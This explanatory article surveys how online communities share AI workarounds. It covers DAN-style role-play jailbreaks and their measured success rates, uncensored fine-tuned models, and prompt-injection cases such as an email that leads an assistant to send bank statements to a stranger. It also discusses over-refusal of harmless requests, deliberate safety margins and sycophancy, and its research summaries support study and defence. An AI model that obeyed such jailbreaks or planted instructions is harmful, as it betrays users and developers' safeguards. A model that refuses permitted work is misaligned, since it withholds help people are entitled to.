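# How online communities share workarounds for AI limitations, biases and safety rules

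## What communities share and what they work around

People who use AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude often share techniques for getting better or different results. They post them on Reddit, in Discord servers, on prompt websites and in public code repositories, where other users copy, change and repost them. A workaround is any shared technique for getting a result that a model does not give by default. Many workarounds are prompts, the text a user gives a model.

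Prompting guides recommend assigning the model a role, typically with a line like "Answer as an expert in this field", in the hope of more detailed and accurate answers. Assigning a role is also common in jailbreaks, which are prompts, or series of prompts, that get a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Kumari, in *Explained*, a guide that the Indian newspaper Business Standard published in November 2026, describes users who ask a model to act as a researcher or cybersecurity expert who is not bound by the usual restrictions. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists role-play among manual jailbreaking methods in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

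In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts. They collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023, 1,405 of which the platforms' users had marked as jailbreaks. When they mapped the prompts by meaning, using a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, most jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts that ask ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story. Software that sorts prompts by meaning would therefore struggle to separate them. Human readers could tell them apart, and the three people who labelled a sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts agreed almost perfectly with one another. Since the role alone is little help in identifying a jailbreak, a reader has to look at the rest of the prompt, for instance at whether it exempts the character from the developer's rules.

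### Limitations, biases and safeguards

Some workarounds deal with limitations, such as wrong or shallow answers or a model's failure to retain what the user told it last week. To avoid repeating a project's conventions, a programmer may write them into a file that the coding assistant loads at the start of every session, and then publish the file. Other workarounds deal with biases, which include slanted or stereotyped answers and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To counter sycophancy, for example, people share standing instructions to give criticism before praise.

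Developers would usually be glad if workarounds for limitations and biases succeeded. Safeguards, which include everything a developer uses to prevent misuse, are different because the developer wants the behaviour that users are trying to get round. Their most visible result is a refusal, when a model declines to do what the user asked.

Users find these categories hard to tell apart because they see only a disappointing answer. Much of the confusion comes from over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program but contains the word "kill" and the name of an animal. When developers strengthen a model's training against harmful requests, the model may also start to refuse more of the harmless requests that resemble them. A user who gets such a refusal has run into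 a safeguard, but it feels like a fault, and it is one because the request was harmless.

The wording of a prompt can affect whether a model refuses, even when the task stays the same. In tests for *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), several older open models refused a task about offensive language more often when the prompt did not insist on an answer. One version of Meta's Llama 2 refused 74% of the time under the loosest wording. On a task about logical inference between sentences, wording made little or no difference. So a user who gets an answer by rephrasing a question may have worked around a quirk of the model without bypassing any safety rule.

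A refusal can also look like a weak answer. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human raters judged whether models complied with requests that only seemed harmful. They were told to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted and offered only superficial advice. An ordinary user without such instructions who gets three paragraphs of generalities will probably conclude that the model has little information on the subject and look for a prompt that gets a better answer.

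Researchers treat over-refusal with methods that closely resemble the workarounds communities share. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tested three methods that require no retraining on four Llama models: telling the model to ignore the word that triggered the refusal, rephrasing the prompt, and changing how much weight the model gives to particular words. They substantially raised the share of safe requests that the models answered, while maintaining protection against unsafe ones. The study also found false refusals across a range of models, most pronounced in long, complex conversations, which short test questions do not reproduce. Because models refuse some safe requests, getting past a refusal is not in itself a sign of misuse.

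### Prompts, instruction files and altered models

Prompts are the easiest thing to share, since anyone can paste one into a chat window. They usually affect a single conversation.

An instruction file is a reusable text file that tells an AI agent how to work. An agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. A skill is an instruction file packaged with any scripts it needs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent first loads a short description of each skill, reads the full instructions only when a task matches, and runs the bundled code only when it needs to. Users can therefore install many skills without filling the limited amount of text that the model can handle at once. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accept packages of this kind, so a skill written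 for one product often works in another.

The most thorough workaround is an altered copy of a model. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's numerical parameters (its "weights"). Some people retrain these models for a language or profession that the original handles badly. Others alter them so that they rarely refuse requests, and upload these "uncensored" models for others to use. Whoever runs an altered copy gets the changed behaviour in every conversation without needing a special prompt.

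Communities tend to call all of this "open source", loosely meaning anything published for free reuse, but only some of it has an open licence. Contributors to the prompt library prompts.chat release their prompts under CC0, which places a work in the public domain and requires no attribution. A prompt in a Reddit comment typically has no licence. Downloadable models vary, and some have licences that forbid certain uses. People reuse all of these in much the same way, whatever the legal terms.

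### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text by training on a vast collection of writing. At that stage it may continue a request for help with a crime as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then train it further on example conversations in which the assistant answers well or declines. They also collect people's ratings of its answers and adjust the model to make highly rated answers more likely, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The trained model declines certain kinds of request out of a learned tendency, not by checking them against a list of rules, which is one reason rewording a request can change the outcome.

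A control test by Shen and colleagues gives some idea of how much training on ratings increases refusals. Before trying any jailbreaks, they asked six models from 2023 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. Dolly, an open model without training on ratings, answered 86% of the time. ChatGLM, which is about the same size but had such training, answered 60% of the time. Vicuna answered 48% of the time. It had no such training itself, but its makers trained it on the output of a model that did, and it seems to have learned some refusals that way. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 41% of the time. The figures are high partly because the areas included legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying, which the models often supplied.

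Further controls surround the trained model. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer or operator gives a model before the user writes anything. NIST's example is a line telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant. A system prompt mostly describes the job, but it can also contain prohibitions. Classifiers are separate models that label requests or answers as allowed or prohibited and can block them. Developers also monitor use afterwards for patterns of abuse and set account rules about who may use which functions.

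Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described such a set of layers in a July 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5. The model's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups, which range from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging and installing security patches. The groups in between cover activities that serve both attackers and defenders. For example, professional security testers write working exploits as part of their job, but Anthropic blocks this for now because it lacks good enough controls to limit access to people it can trust.

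Anthropic also blocks more than the danger strictly requires. Under what it calls a "safety margin", a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and some harmless requests fail that test. Anthropic writes that it would prefer to allow these requests but blocks them out of caution, and that it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Over-refusal is therefore partly deliberate. Blocking a programmer's ordinary debugging question is a mistake about that question, but the developer chose the overall rate of such mistakes.

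The effect of a workaround also depends on which layers are in place. A reworded prompt has to get past both the model's training and the classifiers, and the developer may still notice it later and close the account. A person who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove the refusals, which NIST calls "fine-tuning circumvention". The developer's classifiers, monitoring and account rules are also absent when the model runs on that person's own computer, unless someone adds them.

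### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Users jailbreak a model to get a result that its safeguards would block, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, and the user is normally the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a person who asks an assistant to research apartments. Someone has planted an instruction in one listing to recommend that apartment regardless of the person's criteria. In a worse case from the same article, a deceptive email causes an assistant with access to the mailbox to send bank statements to a stranger.

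These attacks work because models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that tells the system to approve the application. The recruiter regards the CV as data and the scoring request as an instruction, but the model receives both as a single stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Older injection attacks on databases can be prevented because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix, and advises designers to limit the damage a misled model could do.

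Developers try to teach models which instructions should take priority. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents data for training models to rank instructions by how much they should trust the source, whether that is a system message, a developer, a user or a web page. A model that ranked them perfectly would resist both jailbreaks by users and instructions planted in web pages, since both are attempts to override a source with more authority.

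That overlap may be why people mix up the names. Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read blog, complained that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. Official usage does not fully settle the matter, because NIST reserves "indirect prompt injection" for instructions planted in a web page or document but uses "direct prompt injection" when the main user supplies instructions that compete with the system prompt. Shen and colleagues likewise list prompt injection as one of the strategies used in jailbreaks. For shared workarounds, it is more useful to distinguish cases by who is acting against whom, because a downloaded instruction file has both a user and an author. The user may only want tidier code, while the author may have added a line for their own benefit.

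### From image prompts to skill registries

People were publishing prompts before ChatGPT existed. In 2021 a community formed on Twitter around programs that turn text into pictures, and its members found that adding certain phrases made the pictures better. Oppenlaender (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Modifiers for Text-To-Image Generation*, followed this community from October to December 2021 and made 885 images himself to learn the craft. He sorted the phrases into six types, including style terms, "quality boosters" and "magic terms", which have little to do with the subject and are added to produce surprises. The default prompt of one popular program included "Trending on artstation", a reference to a website for professional artists. Nobody could work out from a picture alone which words had produced it, so newcomers depended on what others published. Some artists kept their prompts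 secret, especially when they sold the images, but others posted theirs, and guides and searchable databases followed.

Five days after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the developer Fatih Kadir Akın created Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a public collection that anyone could use and add to. It was a workaround for a missing feature, because ChatGPT did not yet save past conversations and he wanted somewhere to keep his prompts. The collection is now online as prompts.chat. Shen and colleagues examined a version with 166 prompts, which gave the model roles such as translator or storyteller, and found two jailbreaks among them.

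Jailbreaks also appeared in December 2022, though the researchers found fewer than ten from that month. The best-known family, called DAN for "do anything now", has ChatGPT play a character who isn't bound by OpenAI's rules. The earliest example in their data was posted on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for prompts in general, where jailbreaks were a small minority. About a month later, variants appeared in other forums and on Discord, and by February people were posting in a forum and on a website devoted only to jailbreaks.

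In October 2025, Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code and published the format as an open standard. Registries soon gathered skills from public repositories and listed them for download without requiring a security check. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two of these registries. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, near-empty files, non-English entries and listings whose source was no longer available.

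By November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had released the first version of a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. According to Kumari, the scale factors in what a jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that capability is, how easily someone can use the technique, and how easily others can find it. Public sharing directly affects the last factor. In the draft scale Anthropic proposed in July, a technique that is already public receives the full score for discoverability.

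## How techniques spread and who spreads them

Most shared techniques begin with trial and error. Someone gets a poor answer or a refusal, rewords the prompt until it works, and posts it. Other users try it, vote or comment on it, and publish their own variants. Somebody may add one of these to a prompt library. A developer who notices the technique can block it, build it into a product, or leave it alone.

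Many techniques never get that far, and the rest lose information along the way. People who post a prompt rarely list their failed attempts. People who copy it often leave out which model version it worked on, and libraries tend to drop the author's name. Someone who finds the prompt a year later may have only the text and no way to tell whether it ever worked reliably.

### From experiment to post

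People who made images with AI in 2021 would run a prompt, look at the picture and adjust the words. Oppenlaender quotes a community guide with a prompt template that started with the medium and the subject, followed by the artist, some details and the name of an image website. Users also discovered that adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary illustrator, produced richly detailed pictures, so many added it whether or not they wanted his style.

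Some of the shared advice may have been wrong. Users would, for example, choose particular seed numbers, which set the starting point of the random process, or fit the canvas size to the subject. Oppenlaender suggests that some of these choices reflected "folk theories", beliefs about cause and effect that may or may not be true. Such beliefs were easy to check in the program he used, because it produced the same picture whenever he reused the same settings. Some later image programs do not, and chatbots usually vary their answers too, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of how often a prompt works.

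On Reddit, people ask for techniques far more often than they post them. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, collected 122,506 posts about AI from 80 forums for creative work and AI tools, covering April 2022 to February 2025. They read 900 of the conversations closely and found 810 relevant. In 372 of these, people were trying to get a tool to work. Of those, 284 were requests for help, and only 20 shared a prompt as an example for others. The proportions are rough because the researchers picked the same number of conversations from each of six themes, but the gap between asking and sharing is large.

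Users most often asked how to do something, and next most often whether a tool could do it at all. Much of the know-how is therefore in replies where one user solves another's particular problem, which a library of only finished prompts leaves out.

On some forums, an automatic comment asks anyone who posts an AI picture or a ChatGPT screenshot for the prompt or a link to the conversation. People also publish failures, but mostly failures by the model. In 46 of the conversations, users documented a limitation they had found, and one user asked for simple prompts that GPT-4 gets wrong. A record of the workarounds people had tried and abandoned would be more useful to someone with the same problem.

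Activity tends to jump after new products are released. Liu and colleagues used a language model to sort the full set of posts by theme, with 81% accuracy when checked against their own coding. Conversations about what models can and cannot do rose from 17 in October 2022 to 285 in December, after the release of ChatGPT. Posts that shared resources, workflows and feedback rose from 161 in September 2023 to 358 in November, after OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT, then fell to 190 in December. Discussion of how to use the tools dropped by about a third between April and June 2023, when Reddit's new charges for outside apps led to widespread protests. The researchers do not claim that these events caused the changes. They also note that experienced creators tend to post less often, so Reddit probably over-represents the problems of beginners.

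### Votes and variants

Jailbreaks are the best-documented case of copying, because Shen and colleagues compared the text of all 1,405 jailbreak prompts in their collection and noted where and when they appeared. The full collection, which also includes ordinary prompts, came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks largely by users' tags and each forum's purpose, so they probably missed some unlabeled ones.

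Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. The researchers conclude that most contributors were amateurs. But the users of 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days and shared an average of nine per account. The owner of the most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

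Other users then tested what these people posted. Commenters on jailbreak posts often discussed whether the prompt worked, and a website called JailbreakChat let visitors vote on whether its prompts did. The site stopped updating after May 2023, and OpenAI released new versions of GPT-3.5 that June and November, so the site's ratings were based on an older version of the model.

To find variants, Shen and colleagues measured how many characters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one prompt into another. They linked prompts that were sufficiently alike, then used a clustering program to divide the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", but they are groups of similar prompts, not people.

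About 91% of families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families typically came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that once a jailbreak has proved effective, people spread it to other platforms and write variants of it, and that jailbreaks that fail to catch on soon disappear.

The earliest large family, made up of the original DAN prompt and its close copies, stopped spreading in October 2023. A second family combined the DAN character with other tactics, such as claiming special authority, and its prompts were more than twice as long. Jailbreaks in general were about one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts and were longest in the months when OpenAI released updated models.

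When Shen and colleagues tested the prompts, length had no statistically significant relation to success, so the added length may not reflect growing sophistication. Some of the extra text may have had no effect, like the image makers' seed numbers. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) measured the complexity of more than 2 million real conversations with chatbots, including some from dedicated jailbreaking communities, and did not find jailbreak attempts significantly more complex than ordinary conversations.

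### Prompt libraries

Jailbreaks usually reached websites last. On average, a family of related jailbreaks appeared there 23 days after it first showed up on Reddit or Discord. Until August 2023, those two platforms supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%.

Much of the growth was on FlowGPT, a site where anyone could upload prompts. It accounted for 405 of the jailbreaks, more than any other source, and two of the large families appeared nowhere else. The researchers attribute the change to a new way of publishing, in which users packaged a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service and used Reddit and Discord more for promotion. Visitors could use the jailbreak without copying the prompt or knowing how it worked. The percentages depend on which servers and sites the researchers selected, and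 including another busy one could have changed them.

People also collect ordinary prompts in libraries, many of them on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Li, Masri and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Management in GitHub Repositories*, looked for repositories (project folders) created between December 2021 and December 2023 that contained prompts but no software. They kept only those with at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like. This left 24,800 English prompts in 92 repositories.

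Eight of the repositories, or 8.7%, held over 90% of the prompts, so a few maintainers decide much of what people find when they look for prompts on GitHub. Researchers who average across all 24,800 prompts are also mostly describing those eight repositories.

The largest topics were marketing tasks, such as planning campaigns and writing promotional emails. Prompts for debugging code and for translation made up only about 7% of the total, but they appeared in over half of the repositories. About three quarters of all prompts had fewer than 92 words.

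Authorship is the most obvious loss at this stage. Of the 67 repositories dedicated to collecting prompts, only five credited any authors, and Li and colleagues note that even those credits are hard to verify. They also found that 2,507 prompts, about 10%, were exact duplicates, some within one repository and others across several. This count excludes copies with even one word changed, so the real amount of copying must be higher. A user who finds the same prompt in three places cannot tell which came first or whether somebody has since improved it.

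Libraries also do little to check what they accept. A spell-checking program found at least one error in 55% of the prompts. Li and colleagues recommend automatic checks like the tests that software projects on GitHub commonly run whenever someone changes the code. These would catch problems such as misspellings, duplicates and missing details like the author and intended use. They would not show whether a prompt improves the answer.

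### How developers respond to a technique

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes a few very active users whose Twitter accounts and repositories became public reference works on jailbreaking after ChatGPT came out. Model developers, who follow the same forums as everyone else, also consulted these users because they urgently needed people who could find weaknesses.

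Companies can build a technique into their products. Someone who runs an image program with "Trending on artstation" in its default prompt gets the effect even if they don't know it began as a community trick. Companies can also add features for sharing techniques. Midjourney, an image generator, gave members profiles that showed their successful pictures with the prompts, according to Oppenlaender.

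Developers can either block a jailbreak technique or leave it alone, and Shen and colleagues saw both in their tests. They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and combined them with 390 questions from the 13 prohibited areas, asking each question five times. They counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of declining or evading it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded.

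| Model (2023) | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

Five of the jailbreak prompts had success rates above 95% on both OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Most of the jailbreaks targeted ChatGPT, and the typical one raised the success rate on Google's PaLM 2 by less than three percentage points.

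Averages across all 13 areas also hide large differences. On questions about illegal activity, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of the time without a jailbreak, 52% with an average one and 100% with the best. On political lobbying, it answered 97% of the time when asked directly, and jailbreaks lowered that to 90%. Some prompts gave the model a role so unrelated to the question that it declined to answer in order to stay in character.

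Popularity was only a rough guide to how well a jailbreak worked. The researchers also tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families, which few people had copied. These succeeded 64% of the time on GPT-3.5, only slightly less often than the widely copied ones, and 16 of the 129 had success rates above 95%.

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5 to see how long the jailbreaks lasted. The average success rate was about 67% in both the March and June 2023 versions but fell to 10% in the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 48%. The model still answered about 41% of direct questions asked without a jailbreak, so it had not become more cautious in general.

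The November version also refused to say what 1 + 1 is when the question came inside one of the old jailbreaks, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that reacted to the jailbreaks themselves. Small automatic changes to the wording were enough to get round it, and raised the best prompt's success rate to as much as 86%. Users who didn't know about the safeguard would have seen only that a popular prompt had stopped working. FlowGPT asked users to name the model a prompt was for, but the label "GPT-3.5" covers both the March version, where the average jailbreak usually worked, and the November version, where it usually failed.

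### A division of labour in 2026

Those results all come from models that developers have long since replaced, and the places where people share jailbreaks have also changed. Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats across platforms, published research on these places in 2026. In it, Ryan Aliapoulios writes that jailbreaking was once a niche interest but has become a "cross-platform ecosystem" in which each platform has its own role.

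According to the summary of the findings in IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, people discover techniques and tools on 4chan, an anonymous message board, develop them together on Discord, and sell them on Telegram, a messaging app. They promote their work on X, formerly Twitter, often with links to Discord servers where others are testing new methods. Aliapoulios told IT Brew that his view of X was "more a subjective interpretation than a data one".

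This differs from 2023, when Shen and colleagues found most jailbreaks on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites. Some of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. Aliapoulios says his company pays more attention to fringe communities on fringe platforms, so people may still be posting jailbreaks on Reddit even though he doesn't mention it. He studied people who want to make money from crime as well as people who share prompts for free.

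Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted over 13 million posts advertising AI services on Telegram in October 2026 and about 10,000 on Reddit, which gives some support to the idea that Telegram serves as a marketplace. Flashpoint is a security company, and its count covers AI services in general. The Telegram figure had more than doubled in a month, which suggests that many of the posts were repeats.

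IT Brew adds that malicious users are hard to track because criminal use is hard to distinguish from merely unethical use. Breaking a developer's rules can be safe and legal but can lead to other misuse. A researcher who reads a 4chan post can see the technique but usually can't tell what other readers intend to do with it.

### Who takes part and why

Many ordinary users try to get past refusals. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, screened a representative sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024. About a third used a chatbot at least once a week, and the researchers analysed full answers from 906 of these regular users.

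The survey asked whether the chatbot had ever refused a task, then whether the person had tried to make it produce what it had refused. It didn't rely on the word "jailbreaking" because people may not think of what they do that way. Of the 906 regular users, 231 (25%) had tried, roughly half of them more than once. They make up 28% of the 834 users whose answers on refusals the paper reports. About two thirds of those who had met a refusal had tried to get past it.

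The three main reasons people gave for jailbreaking were exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits (129 people), entertainment (121), and getting specific information (120). Some gave more than one reason. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may describe most of this better than "jailbreaking". Their broad definition includes people who merely corrected an over-refusal, so the result is not an estimate of how many users wanted prohibited help.

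Among regular users, 32% of men and 16% of women had tried. People who rated their own knowledge of chatbots highly were also more likely to have tried, as were the newest and the longest-standing users. But when the researchers put these characteristics into a single statistical model, none of them reliably predicted who would try. The researchers did not ask whether people had found their technique online or passed it on to others.

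People who publish jailbreaks are a much smaller group. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 of them in December 2022 and January 2023, starting with the most active participants in online discussions and asking each to suggest others. The interviewees included machine learning engineers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not, but only four agreed to take part.

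Participants were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that AI models might cause. *LLM red teamers* (Dolan, 2025), an article about the study on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports that some participants compared the activity to a trance in which they lost hours trying different prompts. Many saw it as a public service because developers could fix a weakness before someone malicious used it. But one prompt engineer worried about the fixes because he thought that if models rarely made things up, people would forget what invented answers look like and stop checking for them.

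Attention also influences what people work on. Another participant told the researchers that sharing jailbreaks rewards whatever causes the most outrage, and described squabbles over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots". He thought the dispute was silly because nobody knew how to solve either problem.

Participants often could not explain why a prompt worked, and many described their methods as alchemy or magic. They compensated by sharing prompts on Twitter, Reddit and Discord and building on one another's discoveries. Nanna Inie told Dolan that the exact wording of an attack seldom carries over from one model to the next, but the general strategies last longer. This is a problem for prompt libraries, which mostly store the wording.

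None of the 28 interviewees expressed a wish to harm anyone or to exploit a system for personal gain, and Inie and colleagues included "non-malicious" in their definition of the activity. But the researchers had recruited people who discussed their methods openly and were willing to be interviewed on video. Someone using jailbreaks for fraud would have had good reason to decline. The interviews are strong evidence that many prominent contributors in the first months had harmless motives, but they don't show how common harmful motives were.

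Other sources describe users with political aims. The ICCT (2024), a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, reports that ill-intentioned users jailbreak AI tools to make material for radicalising and recruiting people and for targeting minorities. They may use the same prompt as a hobbyist who only wants to see whether it works.

Some people present bypassing a model's instructions as a civic act. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) gives the example of a social media account that posts Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. A user who suspects that the account is automated asks it to ignore its instructions and provide a cupcake recipe, and it posts one. Everyone reading can then see that a model wrote the earlier messages.

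Day and colleagues call this jailbreaking, although it is closer to prompt injection, since the instructions come from an outsider. They argue that it is a peaceful way to resist manipulation and does little damage if the suspected bot is human, because the person will just be confused. But a better-protected bot would ignore the request and might then pass for a person. The paper does not test how well the method works, and its cupcake example is a widely shared but unverified screenshot.

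### Private groups

Nearly all of this research relies on posts that researchers can find. Discord servers require an invitation, so Shen and colleagues searched a public directory of servers for "ChatGPT", checked the 20 results with the most members, and chose six with suitable channels. This method could not cover small servers, unlisted servers or private messages.

Some groups deliberately keep techniques to themselves. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to get from Discord to the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Researchers who read the comments found users asking one another not to post the prompts publicly, so that developers would not notice them. Such delays can be measured only for techniques that eventually get out, because a jailbreak that never left a private server would not appear in the data.

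Better-hidden prompts may last longer. Of the 16 most effective jailbreaks from the smaller families, eight came from Discord and two from Reddit. Three jailbreaks from these families still had success rates above 80% on the November version of GPT-3.5, and two of those came from Discord. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit users' reasoning that publicity gets a technique blocked. If the users are right, public collections over-represent jailbreaks that developers already know about.

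People also keep prompts secret for commercial reasons, as did the artists who sold their AI pictures and whose prompts are largely missing from Oppenlaender's account. Jailbreak sellers have to advertise, so researchers can count their posts on Telegram, but the posts do not have to reveal the prompt. A company that has worked out good instructions for its own staff has no need to advertise them and may see them as an advantage over its competitors.

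## Workarounds for weak performance and whether they help

People who share a tip for better answers have usually seen it work, but the model might have given the same answer without it. In controlled tests, researchers put the same questions to the same model with and without the tip and count the correct answers. They have tested many popular tips this way, and few improve accuracy by much.

### Step-by-step reasoning

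The best-supported tip is to ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. It came from researchers rather than a forum. In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced "chain-of-thought prompting", in which the prompt includes worked examples that show each step. According to *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the method substantially improved results in arithmetic, common-sense and symbolic reasoning, particularly in larger models. Other researchers then replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step", which kept much of the benefit and was short enough for anyone to copy.

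Asking a model to write out its steps probably works because it writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A model that has to state the result of a long calculation immediately has nowhere to work out the intermediate results. If it writes them down first, it can use them for the rest of the answer.

The tip doesn't help with every task. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's scores with people's judgements about robots. When the researchers added the step-by-step sentence, GPT-4 sometimes gave no reasoning, or gave it after the score, too late to affect the result. When they required reasons first, its scores matched people's judgements less well than without the instruction.

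Developers have since built the technique into reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps whether or not the user asks. *Temperature-Dependent Performance* cites research by Lennart Meincke and others that found minimal benefit from explicitly asking these models to reason, and suggests that simple, direct prompts may be better. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) adds that the request may interfere, because it can impose a style and format that don't suit the model. In one example, a model specialised in mathematics received only the problem and wrote a step-by-step solution with the right answer. Reasoning models have made this tip largely redundant, though it is still worth trying on older or smaller models.

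### Expert roles

The usual argument for giving a model an expert role is that its training data include writing by both specialists and amateurs, and the role steers it towards writing like the specialists. This could change the vocabulary and level of detail, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some studies found that giving a model a role improved its reasoning and helped it adapt to a specialist field, but Zheng and colleagues found that adding a role to the system prompt did not reliably improve answers to factual questions. These findings are compatible because an answer can become more useful to a specialist without containing more correct facts. Someone who tells a model to act as a tax lawyer may get an answer that reads like a tax lawyer's letter and mistake its style for accuracy.

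### Offers of money and threats

In late 2023, a social media post claimed that ChatGPT gave better answers when the user offered it a tip. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested this on the version of GPT-3.5 then behind ChatGPT and on three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. They used 11,000 questions across 11 tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive or a sentence was grammatical. Some prompts included a promise of a $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 tip for a perfect response, and others included a remark that there would be no tip. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the Llama models labelled by their number of parameters in billions.

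| Addition to the prompt | Llama 2 (7) | Llama 2 (13) | Llama 2 (70) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 78.6 |
| "I won't tip" | 35.3 | 55.2 | 63.1 | 78.0 |
| $1 | 52.0 | 57.9 | 62.1 | 78.2 |
| $10 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 61.0 | 78.3 |
| $100 | 50.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 | 78.2 |
| $1,000 | 47.8 | 52.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Offering the smallest model $1 raised its accuracy by about ten points. Every offer lowered the largest Llama's accuracy, and larger sums lowered it more. ChatGPT, the model the post was about, barely changed. Salinas and Morstatter suggest that larger models are less affected by irrelevant words, which fits the ChatGPT result but not the eight-point drop on the largest Llama.

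The researchers also tested trivial changes to the prompt. Adding a single space at the beginning or end changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, but its overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.2 points because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Someone who tried the space on only a few questions could have concluded that it helped.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

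Some users recommend threats instead, on the theory that a model will answer more carefully when something is at stake. *Mind Your Tone* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, did best when the prompt had a threatening tone. The paper suggests that the threat may have triggered a "thinking" mode that spends more computation on the question, but this is conjecture. If it is right, a user could get the same benefit by turning on that mode directly.

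### Output formats

Programmers often ask for answers in a fixed format such as JSON, a standard way of labelling data, so that other software can read them. In Salinas and Morstatter's test, specifying a format changed at least 10% of the answers. ChatGPT was most accurate with no specified format (79.6%) and about five points less accurate in XML, another labelled format.

The results were hard to predict. Asking ChatGPT for JSON in the prompt gave 78.5% accuracy. When the researchers kept that prompt and switched on an OpenAI setting that forces valid JSON, accuracy fell to 73.2%. CSV, a plain table format, tied for the lowest accuracy across all tasks but narrowly had the highest on film reviews. The largest Llama model was most accurate with JSON. Programmers who need a particular format still have to ask for it, but they should check how it affects accuracy on their actual task.

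### Politeness and the Prompting Science Reports

Users also disagree about whether to be polite to a model. Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in a paper also called *Mind Your Tone*, rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. It scored 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones, a difference equivalent to two questions out of 50.

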